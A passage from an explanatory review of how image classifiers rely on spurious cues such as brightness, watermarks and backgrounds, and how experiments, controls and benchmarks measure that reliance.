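| Stickers | 75.4% | 32.6% |

Guessing would be wrong about 94% of the time, so the model could still recognise many of the distorted pictures, even though it had probably never seen any like them. It did best on the change in brightness. Further training removed more than half of the errors for every distortion, which suggests that much of the original difficulty arose because the distortions were unfamiliar, not because they removed information from the pictures. Because the extra training images included all six distortions, the experiment does not show whether training on one helps with another. Leaving each distortion out of the training in turn, then testing on it, would show this.

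The researchers also compared 58 vision models with 19 people. The best model was far more accurate than the best person on the brightness chessboard, the shapes and the stickers, and about equally accurate on the other three. A few years earlier, people were far more accurate than networks on unfamiliar distortions.

However, LAION-C, like ImageNet-C, does not tie any distortion to a label, so a model can score well and still rely on a spurious cue. Web images can also contain the cue itself. In the watermark experiment, LAION also contained pictures of cartons with watermarks, and CLIP models, which learn from web images and their captions, became 12 to 16 points more accurate on cartons when a watermark was added. More varied data made the cue much less harmful but did not remove it. Across all classes, the watermark lowered the CLIP models' accuracy by only about 4 to 5 points, compared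 with 26.7 for ResNet-50.

### Widening the set of known changes

If a classifier is protected only against the changes in its groups, one remedy is to add more changes to those groups. Li, Evtimov and colleagues did this with a separate last layer for each augmentation and a second classifier that estimates which layer suits an image. On the car images, this kept the error at 5.4% with a misleading background, 6.0% with a misleading object and 9.2% with both. But someone had to identify the two cues beforehand. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that tests of such methods mostly check for known cues, so they can miss a shift in reliance to an unknown one. *MiMu* (2025), which presents a method for reducing several shortcuts at once, also leaves unknown shortcuts as an open problem.

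Alavi tried to find the cues automatically. The procedure compares photographs that a trained classifier gets wrong, or nearly wrong, with those it classifies most confidently. A vision-language model describes both sets, and a language model turns the differences into hypotheses, such as "the background matters". An image generator then edits photographs to test each hypothesis, and another model checks that the edit has not changed the object. The classifier's response to the edits shows whether it uses the cue. The procedure then trains the classifier on the edited photographs, penalizing it when an edit changes its output.

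The table gives worst-group error rates. For "exact edits", the procedure only has to choose from a library of correct replacements for the cues in that dataset.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Generated edits | Exact edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, background and watermark | 33.5% | 21.1% | 2.0% |
| Birds, background | 25.9% | 20.0% | 6.5% |
| Cars, background and object | 80.0% | 28.0% | 5.9% |
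| Dog breeds, one background per breed | 44.9% | 26.8% | not available |
| Dog breeds, several backgrounds per breed | 65.9% | 53.5% | not available |
| Blond hair, gender | 55.2% | 57.2% | not available |

Generated edits helped on five of the six datasets, but much less than exact ones where both were available. The procedure usually found the right cue, but the image editor was less reliable, and only 14% to 43% of the accepted background edits changed the type of background. For hair colour, the checks rejected the edit that changed gender, which left few useful edits. In one comparison, Alavi replaced the language models with a network that learned to generate its own edits. It mostly painted over the object, and the results were no better than those of ordinary training.

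Edits that damage the object are a serious risk because they teach the classifier to ignore the core feature. In the experiment with birds and watermarks, Alavi protected the classifier against changes in the background, then replaced the bird in 5% of the edited images without changing the label. Accuracy in the worst group fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. Brightness edits carry a milder version of this risk, since very strong darkening hides the glasses but leaves the label unchanged.

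These error rates measure protection against cues that the procedure had found and edited. For other cues, the relevant result is still the 42.4-point loss in the experiment with eight cues.

Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*, make fuller use of known changes instead of adding new ones. In their main case, two attributes A and B always agree in ordinary data, but in a few extra examples the researchers set B at random, independently of A. The classifier's internal features for A should then be statistically independent of those for B, and their method, RepLIn, adds this requirement to training. Unlike the conditional variance penalty, RepLIn doesn't need pairs of images of the same object, but it does need labels for both attributes.

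They demonstrate the problem with 40,000 artificial data points, of which 400 have a random B. An ordinary network predicted A correctly for 99.97% of the ordinary data but only 58.6% of the data with a random B. A and B still match by chance in half of the data with a random B. If the network is as accurate on those points as on ordinary data, it is right on about 17% of the points where A and B disagree. Showing the 400 examples more often raised accuracy on data with a random B to 68.7%, or about 44% where A and B disagree, by the same estimate. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary data to 93.2%. The features for A and B became less dependent on each other but remained far from independent.

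Sreekumar and Boddeti report that RepLIn is more robust than ordinary training on facial attributes and toxic text. Their test data shift the same attribute that they randomised in training, so the result shows better protection against a known change but gives no reason to expect protection against a different one.

Alavi points out that two causal models can produce exactly the same training images and labels but imply different correct labels whenever a cue reverses. No training method can determine by itself which model is right. Pairs of images of the same face at different brightness show that brightness does not determine the label, but they don't rule out any other cue that always accompanies glasses.

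## What a rise in error proves about reliance on a cue

When the relation between brightness and glasses reverses, the pooled network's error rises by 33 points, to 37%. Reliance on brightness would cause such a rise, but so could a loss of detail in the photographs. The flipped test set darkens every portrait with glasses, and a thin dark frame can disappear against a dark face. It also brightens every face without glasses, which can wash out detail around the eyes. The aligned set darkens only portraits without glasses, so the darkening cannot hide any frames. A classifier that never used brightness could therefore make more mistakes on the flipped set.

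### How much damage could explain

A rough calculation limits how much of the rise this explanation can account for. It assumes that darkening hides glasses once it passes some threshold and that brightening does no harm. If half the test photographs show glasses, darkening would have to hide them in 66% of those photographs to produce all 33 points. At β = 20, 66% of photographs change by more than 8.3 points, so a fall in lightness of about 8% would have to be enough to hide glasses. If brightening misled the network about bare faces equally often, the threshold would be about 22 points, which is still a mild change. If glasses instead disappear when lightness falls by half, darkening hides them in 8% of the photographs that show them and adds about 4 points to the flipped error.

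The network may stop detecting glasses sooner than a person would because it receives very small images and its training data contain no darkened glasses. Multiplying lightness by 0.8 also reduces the contrast between frame and skin by a fifth, so filters that have adapted to brightened frames may respond too weakly. Such mistakes come from unfamiliar images and can occur even if the glasses are still visible and the network does not treat darkness as a sign of a bare face.

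Image damage is a much weaker explanation for the errors in the image-quality experiment. Its flipped set compresses only the bare faces, so compression cannot hide any glasses. The pooled network is wrong on 65% of this set. If the classes are equal in size, then even if the network misclassified every bare face, it must also have missed the glasses in 30% of the unaltered photographs. Unfamiliarity could still contribute, because the training data contain no uncompressed photographs of people with glasses.

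### Random brightness as a control

One can measure the effect of damage with a control experiment. It trains the same network on the same photographs but chooses the direction of each brightness change at random:

b = [100 + s·e]₊

Here s is +1 or −1 with equal probability, whatever the label. Glasses and bare faces both occur at every brightness, so the artificial brightness change does not help predict the label. This network's error on the flipped set is the baseline, and any error the pooled network makes beyond that comes from the way its training data paired brightness with glasses.

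That excess still includes mistakes caused by unfamiliarity, because the control network was trained on darkened glasses and the pooled network was not. Another network, trained only on unmodified photographs with neither the artificial cue nor darkened glasses, would help to separate these mistakes from those caused by reliance on the cue. If its flipped error is close to the floor, unfamiliarity matters little.

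To see how the control works, take the earlier worked example with d = 1, and suppose that darkening makes a fifth of the faces with glasses look bare. This doesn't affect ordinary training, which never darkens faces with glasses. In the control, the best rule is to answer "glasses" whenever the core measurement is above zero.

| Test set | Ordinary training | Random brightness in training |
|---|---|---|
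| Aligned | 7.9% | 15.9% |
| Flipped, no damage | 50% | 15.9% |
| Flipped, a fifth of darkened glasses hidden | 54% | 23% |

With damage, the control network's error rises by 7 points between the aligned and flipped sets, even though it ignores brightness. Subtracting the floor from the ordinary network's flipped error leaves 31 points, compared with 34 without damage. The two numbers differ because some photographs would be misclassified for either reason, so the effects are not additive.

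Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen did not run this control. In all their brightness training sets, they brightened photographs of people with glasses and darkened photographs of people without. This includes the sets that pair a photograph with a copy of itself, since the brightness of both versions comes from the same distribution.

The penalised network has the same architecture as the pooled network and an error of 25% on the flipped set, so at least 12 of the pooled network's 37 percentage points of error cannot come from information that the editing destroyed. The remaining 25 points could come from destroyed information, the unfamiliar look of the edited images, remaining reliance on the cue or ordinary mistakes.

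The gender experiment tested whether any penalty on variable outputs would help. Penalising the variance over all images, or over all images with the same label, did not lower the flipped error. This agrees with the earlier result for groups that mix different people.

### What the other two test sets can replace

The photographs in the unmodified test set have not been edited, so if the pooled network makes more mistakes there than a network trained on unmodified photographs, the cause cannot be glasses hidden by editing. However, this is a weak test of reliance, because in the worked example with d = 1, using brightness adds only 8 points to the error on the unmodified set, compared with 34 on the flipped set. The comparison also needs that second network, which the brightness experiment does not include.

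The all-brightened set avoids darkening. If brightening makes the network classify a bare face as wearing glasses, hidden detail is a poor explanation, because there were no glasses to hide. These new false positives can be counted by comparing the same bare faces in the unmodified and all-brightened sets. But the two sets can't be used to measure how often darkening hides real glasses, so they cannot replace the control.

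### The same control with fur colour

Penzel and Denzler (2026), in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs and included a similar control. They trained one network on dark cats and light dogs, another on light cats and dark dogs, and a third on all the photographs. In the full training set, about 44% of the cats and 47% of the dogs are dark, so colour is almost unrelated to species. The table gives error rates calculated from the accuracies in the paper's supplement.

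| Training photographs | Dark cats and light dogs | Light cats and dark dogs |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.5% | 10.8% |
| Dark cats and light dogs | 6.1% | 54.2% |
| Light cats and dark dogs | 51.6% | 7.3% |

The control network, trained on all colours, makes few mistakes on either test set, so neither set is especially hard to classify. When the colours are reversed, the other two networks have error rates about 43 and 44 percentage points higher than the control's. They were trained on half as many photographs, but this can explain little of the difference, since each has a lower error rate than the control on the kind of photograph it was trained on.

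These test sets use the animals' real fur colours, so no editing could have damaged the images. But dark and light dogs often belong to different breeds, so the networks may rely partly on features that correlate with colour.

### Counting the answers that change

Error rates compare groups of photographs. A more direct measure compares the network's answers for two versions of one photograph and counts how often they differ. With two possible labels, a changed answer means that exactly one of the two is wrong. If a is the aligned error and f the flipped error, the share of changed answers is

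a + f − 2·(share wrong in both versions).

When f is the larger error, the minimum is still f − a, and the maximum is f + a. For the pooled network, the range is 33% to 41% for brightness and 63% to 67% for image quality. For the network with the penalty and an unknown brightness intervention, the range is 19% to 31%.

Counting changed answers requires no labels, and it detects effects that cancel out in the error rate. If brightening corrects the answers for 10% of the photographs and makes the answers for another 10% wrong, the error rate stays the same, but 20% of the answers change. Damage to the image can also change an answer, so it helps to count bare faces separately.

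Veitch and colleagues avoided most of the damage problem in an experiment with product reviews. They attached a meaningless marker to common words, turning "the" into "thexxxxx", and made the marker's presence correlate with the review's score. Adding or removing the marker hardly affects what a review means. When they switched the marker, 1.4% of the answers changed with a penalty suited to the causal structure of the data, compared with 2.8% at best with an unsuitable penalty.

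Counting changed answers misses changes in the network's output that don't cross the decision threshold. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen therefore also measured how much the output varies among test photographs of the same person. In the gender experiment with balanced groups, the variance for women was 74 with pooled training and 1.6 with the penalty.

These variances depend on the scale of the outputs. The pooled network's variance for women was 71 when 99% of the grouped images showed men and 2,525 when all of them did, although its flipped error was about 50% in both cases. Dividing by the variance between groups removes this dependence, and Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen also use that ratio.

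### The spurious score

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a measure that counts changes in only one direction. Suppose a cue accompanies class j in training. One takes images without the cue that the network does not assign to class j, adds the cue, and counts how many it now assigns to j:

spurious score = P(answer with cue = j, given that answer without cue ≠ j).

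In one study, a network counted as "spurious" if its score was above 0.85 for any cue and "normal" if its score was below 0.1 for all cues and classes. The cues were a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background.

For the brightness cue, one would brighten bare faces that the network has classified correctly and count how many it now labels "glasses". The result depends on how much one brightens them. In the worked example, raising the brightness of bare faces from the unmodified set by d gives these scores:

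| Strength of the link, d | Flipped error | Spurious score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.08 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.34 |
| 2 | 91% | 0.87 |

At d = 0.5, the classifier gives brightness half as much weight as the core feature, yet its score falls below the cut-off for a normal network. The cut-offs suit an experiment that needs two clearly different kinds of network, but they work less well for judging a network that relies on both the cue and the core feature.

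Adebayo and colleagues needed such networks to test whether explanation methods, such as heatmaps, reveal reliance on a cue. The methods did poorly when users did not know which cue to look for, especially with the blurred background. Some heatmaps also highlighted a cue that the network did not use. In a study with 200 participants, no method helped people find a cue they had not been told about.

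### Measuring the response to a gradual change

Comparing two versions doesn't show what happens between them. Penzel and Denzler use a four-step method to change a property gradually and measure the response for a single image.

1. Choose a property, such as fur colour, and make a series of versions of the image in which it changes little by little. Penzel and Denzler mostly use an image-editing model that follows a written instruction, and they increase the strength of the instruction from one version to the next.
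2. Give every version to the classifier and record its output, such as the probability of "cat".
3. Estimate the slope of the output at each version, remove the minus signs, and take the average. With N versions, this is (1/N)·Σ|slope|, the expected property gradient magnitude. A value of 0.01 means that the output changes by an average of one percentage point per step.
4. Shuffle the outputs 10,000 times and recalculate the average each time. The response is statistically significant if fewer than 1% of the shuffled series give a result as extreme as the original.

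For brightness, the first step needs no image-editing model, because we can vary b directly. Suppose the probability of "glasses" is 10%, 15%, 40%, 80% and 90% at b = 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120. We calculate the slope at each middle value from its two neighbours, and the slope at each end from that value and its one neighbour. The slopes are then 5, 15, 32.5, 25 and 10 percentage points per 10-unit step in b, with an average of 17.5.

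Taking absolute values matters when an effect reverses. Penzel and Denzler give the example of a program that estimates age. Its estimate may rise as brown hair turns grey but fall when the hair becomes completely white, because some young people bleach their hair. Comparing only brown and white hair could miss both changes.

The significance test compares the outputs' original order with shuffled orders. Shuffling makes a smoothly rising series jagged, so the original average slope is unusually small compared with the slopes of the shuffled versions. A regular zigzag can have an unusually large average slope. The test can therefore detect an orderly response that is far too small to matter.

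Penzel and Denzler darkened the fur of a light dog. The two colour-biased networks had gradient scores of 0.0109 and 0.0110, and their answers changed with the colour. The network trained on all colours always answered "dog", but its score of 0.0099 was also significant. A significant score therefore doesn't show that a network learned the cue from a biased training set. Editing may have altered other visible details, or darker fur may have made the dog harder to recognise.

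The difference is clearer over many images. Changing the fur colour of all the test animals gave the biased networks average scores two to four times those of the control network. The contrast was greater in a medical task, where Penzel and Denzler trained networks to tell harmless moles from melanoma, with coloured patches in half of the harmless training images. They then made a patch gradually appear in pictures of melanoma. ResNet-18 averaged 0.0053 after training with patches and 0.0006 after training without them.

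With the biased cat-and-dog networks, the score also correctly predicted whether an edit would change the answer for 82% to 84% of the images, while the best heatmap method for each network did so for 67% to 68%. This comparison somewhat favours the score, because the score is calculated from the same series of outputs in which the answer may change.

Reliance can also vary during training. In an experiment on recognising young faces, one network classified a test photograph correctly after every pass through the training data, but its response to grey hair rose and fell sharply, even late in training. A test of the final network would have measured it at only one point in training.

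### Does an unchanging answer mean good accuracy?

Veitch and colleagues require that the answer never change with the irrelevant attribute, and they call this *counterfactual invariance*. For brightness, this requirement is too strict if it includes every value of b. At b = 0, all photographs are black and identical, so the classifier must give them all the same answer. Invariance then forces it to give that answer at every other brightness too, so it cannot distinguish glasses from bare faces. A useful requirement must therefore exclude changes that destroy the evidence for the label.

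Invariance gives some protection against certain shifts. Veitch and colleagues consider shifts that change how often the attribute goes with each label, because of a common cause or the selection of data, but leave the causal graph and the overall share of each label the same. If the label causes the image, as in the eyeglasses example, the invariant classifier with the lowest loss on the training data also has the lowest loss of any invariant classifier on the new data. This is because it uses only parts of the image that the attribute does not affect, and their distribution within each class has not changed.

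Invariance doesn't guarantee high accuracy. A classifier that always answers "no glasses" is perfectly invariant but wrong about everyone with glasses. When Veitch and colleagues trained a text classifier with too strong a penalty, it gave every input the same answer, and its accuracy in the worst group was zero.

Veitch and colleagues also prove that the best invariant classifier has the lowest worst-case loss only under further conditions. The attribute must carry no useful information of its own about the label, and each of its values must occur with more than one label. The artificial brightness change violates the second condition because b is above 100 only for people with glasses.

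Nor does the guarantee cover new kinds of glasses, a different camera or, as in the earlier example with compression, another spurious cue.

Their experiments with product reviews support the more limited claim. Ordinary classifiers became much less accurate when the association between a review's sentiment and its label reversed, and in one task they did worse than guessing. A penalty that matched the causal structure made accuracy more stable but lowered it somewhat under the training conditions. In another test, the wrong penalty made the classifier more sensitive to changes in sentiment.

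### Do benchmarks for spurious cues agree?

Researchers often judge methods for reducing reliance on a spurious cue by their accuracy in the worst group, such as water birds on land. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* that different benchmarks often rank these methods differently, which suggests that worst-group accuracy does not measure reliance alone. In published results for 22 methods, the best on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, a collection of objects in different surroundings. Across all the methods, accuracies on these two benchmarks were negatively correlated.

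A group can have a high error rate because its images are hard to classify, whether or not a cue misleads the network. Bell and colleagues therefore compare an ordinary network with one whose training gives more weight to images from small groups:

K = log [P(correct labels, reweighted network) / P(correct labels, ordinary network)].

Both probabilities are for the worst group in the test data. A high K means that discouraging the network from using the cue makes the correct labels much more probable, so the cue caused much of the difficulty. The table also gives the standard deviation of the ordinary network's accuracy across groups, in percentage points.

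| Benchmark | K | Spread between groups |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, blond hair | 2.39 | 23.6 |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays | 1.35 | 31.5 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 |
| Coloured digits | 0.80 | 35.7 |
| MetaShift, cats and dogs | 0.18 | 9.8 |
| ImageNetBG, changed backgrounds | −0.01 | 0.7 |
| NICO++ | −0.47 | 11.1 |

Waterbirds and NICO++ have a similar spread in error rates, but reweighting helps only on Waterbirds. Unequal error rates on NICO++ are therefore poor evidence of reliance on a spurious cue. To check the measure K, Bell and colleagues strengthened the link between background and bird on Waterbirds, and K rose. When they added noise to the background, which made the cue harder to use, K fell.

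Benchmarks with a similar K tend to agree more about which methods work best. Bell and colleagues suggest that someone with a new dataset should calculate its K and use the method that does best on the benchmark with the closest K. On most of their test datasets, this gave better results than using the method with the best average over all benchmarks, but on MetaShift it lowered worst-group accuracy from 75.9% to 72.3%.

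Like the random-brightness control, K compares networks that differ in how much their training rewards the cue. But one could not calculate K from the original brightness training set, because reweighting needs at least a few brightened bare faces and darkened faces with glasses, and that set has none.

### Cues that persist inside the network

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, report that image classifiers keep using visual cues after the cues are removed. Their experiment did not test whether a network still responds to a cue that is absent from the photograph, which would complicate the use of the unmodified test set.

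They start with two versions of an image, one with a local cue and one without. They keep only pairs in which removing the cue lowers the network's score for its original answer. They then run the network on the version with the cue, stop at some layer, replace the internal values at the cue's location with those from the version without it, and run the remaining layers.

This replacement removes most of the cue's effect in early layers but little of it in later layers, because earlier layers have already spread the information to other locations. In 86% to 93% of the pairs, the effect became hard to remove this way, typically after about 60% of the network's layers.

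The unmodified test images don't contain the artificial brightness change, so it has no effect on the network's internal values. Wang and Lu's measure would also reveal little about a change to the whole image, because replacing the values at every location in any layer of a convolutional network reproduces the calculation for the other version of the image.

One comparison helps to interpret the unmodified set. Removing the background cue from test images lowered average accuracy on bird images whose background had matched the label from 98.1% to 93.0%, while worst-group accuracy rose from 75.8% to 85.7%. The fall on matching backgrounds resembles the worked example, where the error is higher on the unmodified set than on the aligned one. Imperfect editing may also account for some of the fall.

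### Cues in natural photographs

The tests so far require someone to choose a cue and usually to edit it. Brightening a whole photograph imitates only one effect of sunlight. Sunlight also casts shadows, changes colours and makes people squint, and sunlit photographs often have sky or trees in the background. A classifier might ignore uniform brightening but use one of these other signs that a photograph was taken outdoors. The test would then underestimate the classifier's reliance on the setting.

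It could also overestimate reliance on brightness itself, because ordinary photographs would contain the counterexamples that the edited training set lacks.

In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023), Neuhaus and colleagues searched the internal features of a network trained on ImageNet for cues that accompany a class without being part of it. For example, a feeder can lead a classifier to label an image "hummingbird". They then built Spurious ImageNet, a collection of real photographs that contain such a cue but not the object.

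If a classifier labels a photograph of a feeder with no bird "hummingbird", damage to the bird cannot explain the mistake. The photograph also includes the shadows, textures and surroundings that a simple edit leaves out. But the test has no matching version of each photograph without the feeder, so leaves or a blurred garden might have contributed to the label. Removing only the feeder would be a way to check. The search for cues can also miss some that matter to other networks.

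A similar test for glasses would use portraits of people without glasses in bright sunlight and people with glasses in dim rooms. A classifier that does well on the artificial flipped set but badly on these portraits probably relies on something other than overall brightness. Editing the shadows, colours and backgrounds one at a time could then show which changes its answer.
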